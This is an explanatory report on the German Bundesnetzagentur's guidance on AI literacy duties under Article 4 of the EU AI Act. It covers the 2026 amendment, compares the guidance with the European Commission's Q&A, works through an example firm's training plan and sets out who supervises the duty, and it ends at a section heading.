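# The Bundesnetzagentur's guidance on AI literacy under Article 4 of the EU AI Act

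## What is the AI literacy duty, and what has the Bundesnetzagentur published about it?

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations that supply or use artificial intelligence to attend to the AI literacy of the people who work with it. AI literacy means, roughly, knowing how to use AI sensibly and what can go wrong with it. The duty has applied since 2 February 2025. Germany's main supervisor for the Act is the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), better known for regulating telecommunications, post, railways and energy grids. It published a guidance paper on Article 4 in June 2025 and revised it after the EU softened the duty in July 2026. Statements about the earlier law and guidance may therefore be wrong for the later versions.

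The AI Act is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It has been in force since August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. Most of its rules depend on risk. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems (such as some of those used in schools or in managing workers) and requires transparency in certain other cases. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes other AI as "largely unregulated". The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies at every level of risk, so it also covers a small firm whose only AI is a chatbot that drafts its letters.

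The AI literacy duty applies to providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. For example, a software company that sells a tool for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer. The duty covers public authorities as well as businesses, and it covers organisations outside the EU if they sell the system in the EU or if its use affects people there. The Act does not cover personal, non-professional use, military systems, or research on systems that are not yet on the market.

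Article 3(56) defines AI literacy as the "skills, knowledge and understanding" that allow providers, deployers and affected persons "to make an informed deployment of AI systems" and to be aware of AI's opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. What this requires depends on each group's rights and obligations under the Act. At a meeting in June 2025, Christian Bünnings of the Bundesnetzagentur gave an everyday example in the slides for *Grundlagen der KI-Verordnung und Aufbau von KI-Kompetenz* (2025). He said that people who use a chatbot should know that its answers may be incomplete or wrong, and know ways to reduce that risk.

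The definition of AI literacy includes "affected persons", such as the applicants whose documents the tool sorts, but Article 4 does not oblige anyone to train them. The duty covers an organisation's staff and other people who operate or use AI systems on its behalf. The organisation only needs to bear affected persons in mind when it plans its measures.

### The two wordings of Article 4

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, amended Article 4 along with many other parts of the AI Act. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) quotes the core of the original English wording, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended article from the Official Journal, the EU's law gazette.

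| | Original wording (from 2 February 2025) | Amended wording (from 27 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What organisations must do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level they must reach | "Sufficient", with no further definition | None: no duty to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |
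| Whose literacy | Staff and others who operate or use AI systems on the organisation's behalf | Unchanged |
| What they must take into account | These people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom the organisation will use the systems | Unchanged |
| Tasks for public bodies | None in this article | Support, practical examples and recommendations |

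The original text called for people to have sufficient AI literacy, but qualified this with the words "to their best extent". The amended text drops that result, so there is no longer a level against which the outcome could be measured. Organisations must still take measures that fit the people and the context, and an organisation that does nothing breaches either version.

The size of the change depends on how strictly one read the old text, and people often read it more strictly than its wording required. In the summary of its June 2025 paper, *KI-Kompetenzen nach Artikel 4 KI-Verordnung* (2025), the Bundesnetzagentur wrote that providers and deployers must have a sufficient level of AI literacy. The best-efforts qualifier appears only later, where the agency quotes and explains the article. Heise online's *Federal Network Agency launches AI helpdesk to better advise companies on usage*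 likewise reported that organisations had to ensure a sufficient level in their workforce. The new wording looks like a retreat from these summaries, but it is a smaller change from the actual 2025 text, which already required effort rather than a guaranteed result.

The amended article also has two new paragraphs. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission and the member states to support organisations, particularly small and medium-sized ones, in meeting the duty. It also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance on the Act's information platform. Paragraph 3 requires the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, to adopt recommendations, with common objectives, to help the Commission and the member states promote AI literacy.

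### How the amendment came about

The Commission had wanted to go further, and on 19 November 2025 it proposed removing the duty from organisations altogether. The Commission and the member states would "encourage" providers and deployers to take measures but not require them to. The Commission explained why in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. According to the text in the register of the Council of the EU, stakeholders had told the Commission that a "one-size-fits-all solution" did not suit all providers and deployers, which made a general obligation ineffective. The Commission added that the obligation burdened smaller enterprises in particular.

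Savings were part of the case for changing the AI literacy duty. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports the Commission's estimate that all the changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year, about half of it (€222.75 million) from the change to AI literacy. The real saving is probably lower, because the estimate was for the proposal and the law as adopted keeps an obligation. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical.

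Niestadt reports that the telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA supported the change to AI literacy. The EU's data protection authorities opposed it in a joint opinion, and the consumer organisation BEUC objected to the reversal of the duty. The Standing Committee of European Doctors asked the legislators to keep the obligation to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its negotiating position on 13 March 2026. Parliament followed on 26 March with a position that put the duty back on organisations in a softer form. The vote was 569 to 45 with 23 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's (2026) summary from before the vote, providers and deployers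 should support the improvement of their staff's AI literacy, while the Commission and the member states encourage it in society at large.

Negotiators from Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council approved it on 29 June. The resulting law was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

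The outcome on AI literacy is close to Parliament's position. The recital changed along with the article. In the signed text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the objection is now to "stringent obligations to ensure a sufficient level" rather than to a general obligation. One sentence from the Commission's draft is almost unchanged. It says AI literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions", which made more sense in a proposal to abolish the obligation than in a law that keeps one.

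### What the Bundesnetzagentur has published

The agency's main text from before the amendment is a seven-page "Hinweispapier" (roughly, a paper of notes), dated only "June 2025". In it the agency quotes the definition of AI literacy and the original Article 4, explains what organisations should do and what the Act does not require of them, and suggests four steps for building AI literacy. The paper ends with free sources of help and two company examples. The trade association IVD Süd has a copy online, while the agency's own website now has the revised guidance.

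The agency presented the same four steps on 24 June 2025 at a 90-minute network meeting on the basics of the AI Act and on AI literacy. According to one slide, four in ten companies that use AI offered their staff some kind of AI literacy measure. The agency also answered participants' questions in writing, sometimes more concretely than the paper does, for instance on employees who use AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

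On 3 July 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur launched the AI Service Desk, an online information service aimed mainly at small and medium-sized companies and start-ups. Karsten Wildberger, the federal minister for digital affairs, presented it at a conference in Frankfurt as a sign of the "business and innovation-friendly" supervision the government intended. Its main feature is the compliance compass, an interactive questionnaire that helps users check whether the AI Act applies to their system and which rules might apply. In its press release, the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) also promised guidance on AI literacy and information about free training for employees. In a survey of AI use that the Bundesnetzagentur (2025) published the same month, companies named lack of time, lack of skilled staff and legal uncertainty as obstacles. The agency concluded that companies already using AI needed more help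 in building their employees' AI literacy.

The Bundesnetzagentur's guidance page, *AI literacy*, succeeds the paper. It follows the paper's structure and keeps much of its wording, but it quotes the amended Article 4 in full and mostly refers to supporting the development of literacy, where the paper referred to ensuring it. The agency also reduced the four steps to three. In November 2026, the English page still had two versions of the list of what the Act does and does not require, one in the new wording and one in the old. The old version included a recommendation to document "measures for ensuring AI literacy".

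The agency's general FAQ adds almost nothing. Its answer on AI literacy restates the definition in three bullet points and does not mention Article 4 or what an organisation has to do. Another answer, on the Digital Omnibus, lists "changes to AI literacy requirements" among the simplifications but gives no details.

### The agency's position in June 2025

When the paper came out, Article 4 had applied for about four months, and Germany did not yet have a law naming an authority to supervise it. The Bundesnetzagentur was working under an organisational decree, issued by the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy on 4 April 2025, that covered only preparatory work. The agency had no supervisory powers under the AI Act, so it could not order a company to train its staff or penalise one that had failed to.

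The Bundesnetzagentur stated on the first page that its notes were for orientation only and were neither binding instructions nor binding interpretations. It described them as first pointers, offered because Article 4 already applied and subject to what the national implementing law would provide. In a footnote, it called the four steps an aid to orientation and not a legal requirement. When participants in the June meeting asked about checks and possible sanctions, the agency answered that, on sanctions, they would have to wait for the implementing law.

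That law, the KI-MIG, came into force on 29 July 2026, two days after the new Article 4, and made the agency a market surveillance authority, which checks compliance with the Act. In its announcement, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) again listed help with AI literacy among the services of the AI Service Desk. Its texts on AI literacy are still non-binding. The guidance page lacks the paper's opening disclaimer, but the start page of the agency's AI section, the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Act*, has an equivalent. It states that the information on these pages is guidance and that only the national courts and the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act bindingly. The start page also links to the announcement of the agency's new role, but still describes the agency as "currently set to play a key role", with preparations under way.

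## Who must be trained, to what level and how, according to the guidance?

According to the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance page, organisations should support the AI literacy of everyone who operates or uses AI on their behalf. They can choose the level and form of training but should be able to justify their choice. Most of this advice was already in the 2025 paper. The main changes are that the agency no longer asks for a "sufficient" level and now recommends setting goals and checking whether the training met them.

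### Who the measures are for

The guidance applies to providers and deployers of any size and in any sector, and it expressly includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The measures are for employees and others who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf, such as contractors and service providers. This would include a freelance translator who runs a publisher's texts through the publisher's AI software. This part of the page is almost the same as in the 2025 paper. The agency has added only that the Commission and the member states support organisations in the task.

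At the June 2025 network meeting, someone asked how Article 4 treats "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use for work without their employer's knowledge. The Bundesnetzagentur answered that organisations should tell their employees openly which AI applications they may use for which tasks. The agency did not say whether an employer must also train people in tools it has not approved.

### What level they need

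In the 2025 paper, the Bundesnetzagentur did not define a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. Organisations could decide, to the best of their knowledge and belief, how to ensure it. The guidance page follows the amended Article 4 and sets no level.

The advice on assessing training needs is nearly unchanged. These needs depend on the AI systems, the context and its risks, people's tasks and how much they already know. Someone who uses a chatbot to polish emails needs less training than someone who uses AI to assess loan applications. A data scientist may need no introduction to machine learning but know little about the law.

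The organisation's decisions should be "plausible and understandable". The 2025 paper's German word for "understandable", *nachvollziehbar*, means that another person can follow the reasoning. An employer should therefore be able to explain why a receptionist gets an hour of training and a recruiter gets a day. The agency gives no minimum number of hours, no test score and no example of an implausible decision, so borderline cases are hard to judge. But it says that a standardised solution cannot meet such varied needs. One general video for all staff would be hard to defend if some of them worked with a high-risk system.

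The guidance page also says that it is in an organisation's own interest, and therefore its responsibility, to "ensure a high level of AI literacy". The agency argues that this leads to better decisions, better working conditions, more innovation and easier compliance with the AI Act. Here the agency is encouraging organisations to do more than the law requires, and "high" is not a legal standard.

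### What organisations should do and what they can skip

Both versions of the guidance list the same four things that organisations should do:

- make sure that people understand AI in general terms;
- keep in mind whether they are a provider or a deployer;
- weigh the risks that each system poses in the setting where they use it;
- take account of new developments.

The Bundesnetzagentur's June 2025 slides present these four as the minimum. The organisation's role matters because a provider's staff may have to find and fix faults in a system, while a deployer's staff mostly need to use it properly and recognise when it goes wrong.

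The list of things that Article 4 does not require has changed slightly. The 2025 paper listed formalised or standardised training, (external) certification of the measures, an AI officer, and regular advance checks by supervisory authorities. The new list on the guidance page keeps the first three, omits the advance checks, and adds that organisations need not guarantee specific levels of AI literacy. Advance checks are still not required. The amended Article 4 does not provide for them, and the old list, which remains on the page, includes them among the things not required. A company can therefore train its staff itself, without certification or prior approval.

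The old list is the most obvious remnant of the earlier duty, but the new one still includes an instruction to "ensure" a general understanding of AI. Read literally, this would make the employer responsible for what each person actually understands. The amended article rules that out, and the same page contradicts it a few lines later. The sensible reading is that an organisation should offer the basics to everyone who works with AI.

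### The steps

The agency calls its recommended steps "cornerstones". It cut them from four to three by merging refreshing and documentation into one step, and it added evaluation to that step.

| Step | 2025 paper | Guidance page |
|---|---|---|
| Identify needs | Who develops, operates or uses AI systems? Which systems, for what purpose and with what risks? | The same questions, but also about opportunities |
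| Design measures | Consider people's training, experience, knowledge and type of work; the context, including the phase of use; the risk; the organisation's role | Much the same, without "knowledge" and the phase of use; also define goals and responsibilities |
| Refresh | Repeat training regularly, because the concept of AI literacy, people's use of AI and the technology can change | Part of the last step: refresher training for specific needs, for example when systems or their context change |
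| Document | Record the type of measure, its content and length, and the participants | Part of the last step: the same records, plus regular evaluation of the measures |

Each step should produce something the organisation can use in the next. *AI-Act Einstieg in die nationale Umsetzung für KMUs* (Aurin, 2025), a presentation the agency made for small and medium-sized businesses, describes these results for the four-step version. Identifying needs produces an overview of the AI systems with their purposes, risks and users. The organisation uses this overview to develop measures that suit people's roles and responsibilities. It then offers regular refreshers and keeps a record of completed measures, with their contents and participants.

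Some of the changes are minor. The agency's questions now cover opportunities, which were always part of the legal definition of AI literacy. "Knowledge" is missing from the list for designing measures, but the agency still tells organisations elsewhere on the page to consider what their staff already know. The phase of use, which the 2025 paper explained as development, use or output, does not appear anywhere on the current page.

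The new advice on goals and evaluation is more important. After the EU removed the required level of literacy from Article 4, the agency advised organisations to set objectives and check whether they had met them. This is compatible with the amended law because organisations choose their own objectives and evaluate the measures, not each employee. For example, a firm might want its staff to stop entering customer data into a public chatbot. If it found three months later that some still did so, it would need to change the training, but missing its own target would not by itself breach Article 4.

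The guidance sets no interval for refresher training. On the current page, the reasons for holding it are changes in the AI systems, in how people use them or in what the technology can do. An annual course could therefore come too late for a team that gets a new tool between courses, or be unnecessary for a team whose work has not changed.

### What the training should contain

Measures can range from self-study to workshops and advanced training in several stages, and organisations can run them internally or use an outside provider. The agency recommends covering technical, legal and ethical aspects together and building up the content in three stages. It stresses that its suggestions are neither binding nor exhaustive and that organisations should adapt them to their size, sector and technological maturity.

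The first stage is a basic understanding of data and AI. It covers terms and history, an overview of technologies such as machine learning and large language models (the technology behind chatbots), and general opportunities and risks, which the Bundesnetzagentur suggests teaching through use cases or role play. In the second stage, staff learn about their organisation's own AI. This includes the organisation's role (for example, as a developer or user) and the technical side, specific opportunities and risks, and legal classification of the systems it uses. The third stage is training for particular roles, with a technical, legal or ethical focus.

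These stages have changed little since September 2025, when Aurin presented the same three. The examples for the first stage then included neural networks and deep learning, where the current page has large language models. The second stage included "critical assessment" of the systems in use, which the page now words as their specific opportunities and risks.

The agency does not say which employees should reach which stage. The first stage alone would not cover the four things organisations should do, because only the second covers their own role and the risks of the specific system. Even people who only use a chatbot therefore need some of the second stage. This could be short, such as a demonstration of how the firm's chatbot invents sources and how to check whether a source is real.

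Organisations do not have to develop all this material themselves. The guidance page lists free help, including European Digital Innovation Hubs, which advise smaller companies and public bodies, and a German network of about 100 AI instructors who support small and medium-sized businesses. It also lists free online courses from AI Campus and, in an addition to the 2025 paper, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe.

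### What to record

Both versions recommend recording the type of measure, its content and duration, and who took part. At the June 2025 meeting, someone asked whether a short note confirming a person's AI literacy would be enough proof. Without answering directly, the Bundesnetzagentur said that there was in principle no duty to document the measures, but recommended good records of the content, participants, scope and date. It added that these were in the organisation's own interest, partly because of possible liability.

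A note recording only that someone is AI-literate would contain almost none of this. Even a complete attendance list shows only that people took a course, not why it was right for them. The overview from the first step can supply the reasons, so it makes sense to keep it with the list.

### The two company examples in the 2025 paper

The Bundesnetzagentur took both examples, in shortened form, from a collection kept by the European Commission's AI Office. The guidance page no longer includes them, but it mentions the collection.

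Asimov AI is a very small Italian company whose AI systems, none of them high-risk, take over administrative work in legal settings. In introductory talks, it explains to its customers, most of whom have no technical background, how its products work and how they could improve the customers' processes. The talks also cover the types and causes of hallucination (when AI makes things up), its effects on results and ways to reduce it. Asimov AI considers this crucial to human control over the models. The content of the example is useful, but it concerns customers, while the agency's own examples of people covered by the duty are staff, contractors and service providers. It does not describe how Asimov AI trains its own employees.

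EnBW, a large German energy company, is closer to what the guidance describes. It uses AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance, check consumption data and forecast energy use. Beginners get basic training in data and AI, experienced specialists get advanced courses, and decision-makers learn to understand and improve data-based processes. The company also offers training on specific tools and an online curriculum that helps all employees keep their knowledge up to date.

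Neither example includes the training's length, its records or any evidence that it worked. The guidance also has no example of a small company that only uses AI products made by others, although many of its readers probably work for one.

### An invented example: a firm with 40 employees

Suppose all 40 employees of a firm use a chatbot, and the two who handle recruitment also use software that ranks job applicants. The firm bought both products from other companies, so it is a deployer.

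The firm first needs to know how the AI Act classifies the ranking software. It can use the Bundesnetzagentur's compliance compass, which takes less than 15 minutes according to the agency's *Die Risikoklassifizierung nach der KI-Verordnung* (2025). Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, and the employers' confederation BDA (2026) gives the selection of applicants as an example of a high-risk use. The Act makes an exception for systems that pose no significant risk or do not materially influence the decision. But a ranking can determine whose application gets a careful reading, so the firm assumes that the exception does not apply. The AI literacy duty already applies, but the special duties for this kind of high-risk system start only in December 2027, as the law firm SZA notes.

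The firm then writes its needs list:

| | All 40 employees | The two recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| System | Chatbot | Software that ranks applicants |
| Purpose | Drafting letters and summarising documents | Choosing which applications to read first |
| Risks | False or incomplete answers; confidential data entered into the chatbot | Unfair treatment of applicants; too much trust in the ranking |
| Opportunities | Less time spent on routine writing | Faster replies to applicants |
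| Prior knowledge | Little, except for three software developers | Experienced in hiring, new to AI |

If an outside recruiter also used the ranking software for the firm, that person would belong on the list too.

For the chatbot, one of the developers runs a two-hour workshop. The first hour, which the other two developers can skip, covers how language models produce text and what they are good and bad at. In the second hour, everyone asks the chatbot about the firm's own products and looks for mistakes in the answers. They also get a page of rules on which AI tools they may use, for which tasks and with which data. The goal is for people to check the facts before they send out a text written with AI, and the office manager is responsible for following this up.

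The recruiters also attend a half-day course with the software's vendor and an employment lawyer. They learn what data the ranking relies on, how it could disadvantage some groups, and what it means for the firm to be the deployer of a high-risk system. They then rank ten old applications by hand and compare the result with the software's. The goal is for them to be able to explain a ranking and overrule it when they have reason to. The head of personnel is responsible.

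The guidance does not prescribe two hours or half a day of training, but the firm can justify the difference by pointing out that a colleague can spot and correct a mistake in a letter, while an applicant whom the software ranks too low may never find out.

Its record could look like this:

| | Chatbot workshop | Recruitment course |
|---|---|---|
| Date and length | 7 September 2026, two hours | 14 September 2026, four hours |
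| Type | Internal workshop | External course |
| Content | Basics of AI, checking answers, rules on tools and data | How the ranking works, unfair treatment, legal classification, comparison exercise |
| Participants | All 40 by name, with a note that two developers joined for the second hour | Both recruiters by name |
| Goal | Staff check facts before sending texts | Recruiters can explain and overrule rankings |
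| Evaluation | 1 December 2026: 2 of 20 letters had unchecked figures; reminder sent | 1 December 2026: recruiters gave reasons for overruling 6 rankings; no change needed |

The agency recommends recording the information in the first four rows. The last two rows apply its newer advice on goals and evaluation. If the vendor later adds a feature that scores applicants' test answers, the firm should update the needs list and train the two recruiters again. The other 38 employees would not need a new course.

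## How does the guidance relate to the European Commission's questions and answers?

The Bundesnetzagentur and the European Commission give organisations much the same advice on Article 4. The Commission's Q&A answers individual questions briefly, and some answers are more concrete than anything in the German guidance. The Bundesnetzagentur offers a method, which the Q&A lacks. Since July 2026, the German guidance page has also described the amended duty, while the only known text of the Q&A describes the original one.

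### The Q&A and the division of labour

The AI Office, the Commission department that helps to implement the AI Act, held a webinar on AI literacy on 20 February 2025. The Commission published the Q&A on 7 May, building on the webinar, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy*. The Bundesnetzagentur's paper followed in June. Both the paper and the current guidance page link to the Q&A.

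The Commission's *AI Literacy - Questions & Answers* (2025) is no more binding than the German texts. It states that each country's market surveillance authorities, not the AI Office, supervise Article 4 and decide on enforcement. The AI Office explains the duty through examples, webinars and the Q&A. It had no plans to issue formal guidelines like those on prohibited AI practices, and it expected that any further guidance on enforcement might come from the national authorities.

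The Bundesnetzagentur supervises companies in Germany, so where its guidance differs from the Commission's Q&A, the guidance is probably the better indication of what the supervisor will ask. A company with offices in several EU countries may find the Q&A more useful, because authorities elsewhere have no particular reason to follow German advice.

The Commission expected member states to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but Germany took almost a year longer. German companies therefore at first had advice from both the Commission and the Bundesnetzagentur, but no authority supervising them.

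### Point by point

| | Commission Q&A (2025) | Bundesnetzagentur (2025 paper and guidance page) |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the measures | Flexible, with no mandatory format | Flexible, from self-study to courses in several stages |
| Certificate | Not necessary | Not necessary |
| AI officer | Not necessary, and neither is an AI governance board | Not necessary |
| Employees' knowledge | No duty to measure it | No test; the guidance page recommends evaluating the measures |
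| Records | Organisations can keep an internal record | Recommends a record and lists its contents |
| First minimum point | General understanding of AI | The same |
| Second | The organisation's role as provider or deployer | The same |
| Third | The risks of its AI systems | The same |
| Fourth | Build the measures on this analysis and on differences between people and contexts | Take account of new developments |

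The first three minimum points are so similar that the Bundesnetzagentur probably took them from the Q&A. The fourth points differ, but each document touches on the other's fourth point elsewhere. The German guidance deals with people's training and experience in its advice on designing measures, and the Commission mentions the speed of technological change in an answer about AI developers. Still, the German list leaves out the differences between employees, which Article 4 requires organisations to consider, and the Commission's list has no reminder to keep the training up to date.

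The Commission also attached questions to its points, which makes them easier to apply. Under general understanding, for instance, an organisation should ask what AI is, how it works, which AI it uses, and what the opportunities and dangers are. The Commission thus includes the organisation's own tools in general understanding, while the Bundesnetzagentur's suggested content covers them only in the second stage.

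### Where the Q&A is more specific

Article 4 also covers some people who are not an organisation's own staff. The Commission describes them as "persons broadly under the organisational remit" and gives a contractor, a service provider and a client as examples. The Bundesnetzagentur mentions contractors and service providers but not clients.

Two law firms commented on that word. Linklaters' *EU guidance suggests firms may need to train clients and service providers* drew the conclusion in its title, at least for some circumstances. The firm also listed vendors and partners among the people who might need training, but the Commission mentions those in a different answer, about the kinds of initiative that companies had reported. Ropes & Gray was more sceptical in *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*. It could see why a service engineer needs to understand a customer's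 AI, but not yet "why and how" an organisation would be responsible for its clients' literacy. It advised organisations to start with the people they control.

This advice fits the law better. Someone who asks a bank's chatbot about a mortgage does so on their own behalf, not the bank's. The bank's duty would cover a client only in unusual cases, such as a joint project in which the client's employees run the bank's AI software for the bank. The Commission's broader view may explain why the Bundesnetzagentur's 2025 paper used Asimov AI, a company that explains its products to customers, as an example of AI literacy.

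The Q&A covers contractors in more detail than the German guidance. Asked whether service providers that use AI should be contractually obliged to demonstrate AI literacy, the Commission answered that this depends on the type of system and its risk, but that the contractor's people need the right skills for the task, just as employees do. Ropes & Gray said that companies were already passing training requirements on to their suppliers in contracts, and that it expected this to become common.

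The Commission warned that in many cases, relying on an AI system's instructions for use or asking staff to read them "might be ineffective and insufficient" for meeting the duty. In the same answer, it then referred to Article 26 of the Act, which requires deployers of high-risk systems to have trained people overseeing them, and concluded, without the "might", that further measures are necessary. The stricter statement makes sense for high-risk systems. For a translation tool in a small office, the cautious version is more plausible, and a good two-page guide could be enough.

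The Commission based this answer on the old Article 4, which referred to a "sufficient" level of literacy. The warning is still useful under the new wording, because organisations must still take account of what people know and how they will use the system, and an employer who gives everyone the same manual takes account of neither.

The Commission also dealt with several everyday situations:

- **ChatGPT:** A company whose employees use it to write advertisements or translate texts must comply with Article 4. It should tell them about specific risks, such as hallucination. The Bundesnetzagentur gave similar advice in its June 2025 slides.
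- **Human checks:** Having a person check the AI's work does not replace training. That person needs skills that suit the system too.
- **AI developers:** People with a degree or experience in AI development normally count as AI-literate without further measures. But this depends on the tool and on their qualifications, and the employer should ask whether they know the risks of its own systems and the legal and ethical side. An engineer who has built image recognition software may know little about how a recruitment tool can discriminate.
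- **Banks and hospitals:** The AI Office has no special requirements for particular industries, though the industry is part of the context that organisations should consider.

### Where the German guidance is more specific

The Q&A covers what an organisation should think about but not where to start. The Bundesnetzagentur's steps and content stages provide that starting point.

The nearest equivalent in the Q&A is the Commission's description of how it trains its own employees. It offers packages of courses for generalists, managers and developers, and marks each course as essential, highly recommended or recommended. Employees can also find learning material for each AI tool they may use, attend regular question-and-answer sessions and put questions to AI experts in an internal community. The Commission divides its training by type of job, while the Bundesnetzagentur's first two stages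 divide it by depth and only the third by role. A large organisation could use both approaches, but a firm with ten employees hardly needs separate packages for managers.

On records, the Commission wrote only that organisations can keep an internal record of training "and/or other guiding initiatives", which could include a memo about chatbots or an informal question session. Linklaters took this to mean that a record of attendance is enough, but the Commission did not say so. The Bundesnetzagentur's list of what to record is fuller and therefore safer to follow.

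The Commission refers smaller companies to the European Digital Innovation Hubs, of which there were 251 in the EU and eleven other countries. The Bundesnetzagentur lists these too, but adds German services such as the network of AI instructors, who offer workshops and a check of how ready a company is for AI. Its 2025 paper also mentioned a free "train the trainer" course for people who will teach others, but the guidance page no longer includes it.

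### The AI Office's repository of practices

The AI Office collects examples of what organisations do about AI literacy. According to the European Commission's *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025), it published the first version of this collection on 4 February 2025, two days after Article 4 began to apply. The examples came from members of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme in which organisations prepare for the Act and share their experience.

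The AI Office gathered this first batch in a survey between December 2024 and February 2025. A second survey, from April to June 2025, was open to any organisation. Together they produced more than 40 examples, according to the European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy*. The collection has since become a searchable, multilingual website. The Commission's *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices* says it includes formal training, workshops, awareness events and schemes in which colleagues learn from each other. It adds that users can filter the examples by type of organisation and type of practice.

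The Commission checks only that contributions to the repository are transparent and reliable enough to publish. It does not evaluate or endorse the practices. Copying one does not create a presumption of compliance, so a company could not defend itself simply by showing that it had followed a published practice.

The Bundesnetzagentur's 2025 paper left out this warning. It presented its two company examples as part of a collection on implementing the obligation, and a reader could easily have taken them for approved models. The guidance page describes the collection more neutrally as a list of AI literacy practices.

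It is also hard to tell from the repository what works. The Artificial Intelligence Skills Alliance, an EU-funded project, helped the Commission analyse the examples. In July 2026, a reader of the resulting report commented on the Commission's page that organisations with more mature AI governance also seemed to have more structured literacy programmes. The reader wondered whether the programmes had helped these organisations adopt AI responsibly or had followed from their experience with it. About 40 examples, which organisations submitted about themselves, are not enough to answer that question.

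### What has appeared since the amendment

By early December 2026, no version of the Q&A from after 27 July had turned up. The copy on the law firm Sidley's website is the 2025 text, which still refers to a "sufficient level" of AI literacy and gives the start of enforcement as 2 August 2026 in one answer and 3 August in another. The known copies of the Commission's other pages on the subject are also out of date. *AI talent, skills and literacy*, for example, still describes the Digital Omnibus as a proposal.

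Readers of the German guidance page may follow its link to the Q&A and find answers about the earlier duty. They can still rely on most of the practical advice, including the answers on certificates, AI officers and ChatGPT. The answer that employers need not measure their employees' knowledge fits the new law even better than the old one. But readers should disregard the "sufficient level" and interpret the instruction to "ensure" a general understanding as loosely as the same instruction in the German list.

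The amended Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples on the single information platform, which it opened on 8 October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform*, 2025). No examples had turned up by early December 2026, and the article sets no deadline for them.

The repository may become the starting point. In the platform's FAQ, the European Commission said that its original proposal would build on existing efforts such as the repository "instead of enforcing unspecified obligations on operators". But the repository does not currently do what the new article asks for. Companies looking for an example to follow need to know that following it would make them compliant, and the Commission has so far declined to judge that.

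The recommendations have to come from the European Artificial Intelligence Board. At the Board's meeting on 17 September 2026, the Commission said that work on recommendations was under way, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). At the next meeting, on 18 November, member states presented their own work on AI literacy. The summary in the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) mentions no recommendations, and no adopted text had turned up by early December. Unless the Board adopts the text between meetings, companies will probably have to wait at least until the next one, which the Board expects to hold in early March 2027.

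The recommendations will be addressed to the Commission and the member states, so companies will probably notice them mainly through changes in official guidance such as the Bundesnetzagentur's. The Board must consider European competence frameworks, which are structured descriptions of the skills people need. These could include the Digital Competence Framework, which the Commission already encourages people to use. If the Board adopts common objectives based on such frameworks, the Bundesnetzagentur may have to revise its suggestions for training content again.

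## What legal weight does the guidance have, and how was it received?

The guidance is not binding, but since 29 July 2026 the Bundesnetzagentur, which issued it, has been the authority that checks whether most German companies comply. German law has no fine for breaching Article 4 itself. A company that trains nobody could still face an order to change this, a fine for another breach that training would have prevented, or a claim for damages. Legal authors have mostly used the 2025 paper as a practical guide.

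### Who supervises the AI literacy duty

The German law gazette published the KI-MIG on 28 July 2026, in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Section 2 makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority wherever the law does not name another. An ordinary company whose employees use a chatbot therefore answers to the Bundesnetzagentur. The main exceptions are:

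- BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, is responsible for AI directly connected with the regulated business of banks, insurers and other firms it supervises;
- authorities chosen by each federal state are responsible for AI in that state's public bodies, such as schools and the police;
- state-level authorities are also responsible for AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising;
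- existing product authorities are responsible for AI connected with certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

In finance, the supervising authority depends on what the AI is used for. A bank could answer to BaFin for staff who assess loans with AI and to the Bundesnetzagentur for staff who use an AI recruitment tool. BaFin does not have to follow the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance. A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur is supposed to promote uniform answers to common legal questions, but the law provides no binding way to settle disagreements between authorities, according to *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

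Section 12 gives the Bundesnetzagentur the task of providing general information and guidance on the AI Act, particularly for smaller companies, start-ups and public bodies. In 2025 the agency's only basis for this work was a ministerial decree. The new task does not make its advice binding, and a court could still disagree with the advice and with a company that had followed it. It would, however, be awkward for the agency itself to object to such a company.

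When the Bundesnetzagentur announced its new role, it said it would monitor transparency obligations and prohibited AI practices, and it mentioned AI literacy only as something it helps with. This suggests that checks on training may not be its first priority. But its powers cover the whole Act, so companies cannot take the announcement as a promise not to enforce Article 4.

### Why there is no fine for breaching Article 4

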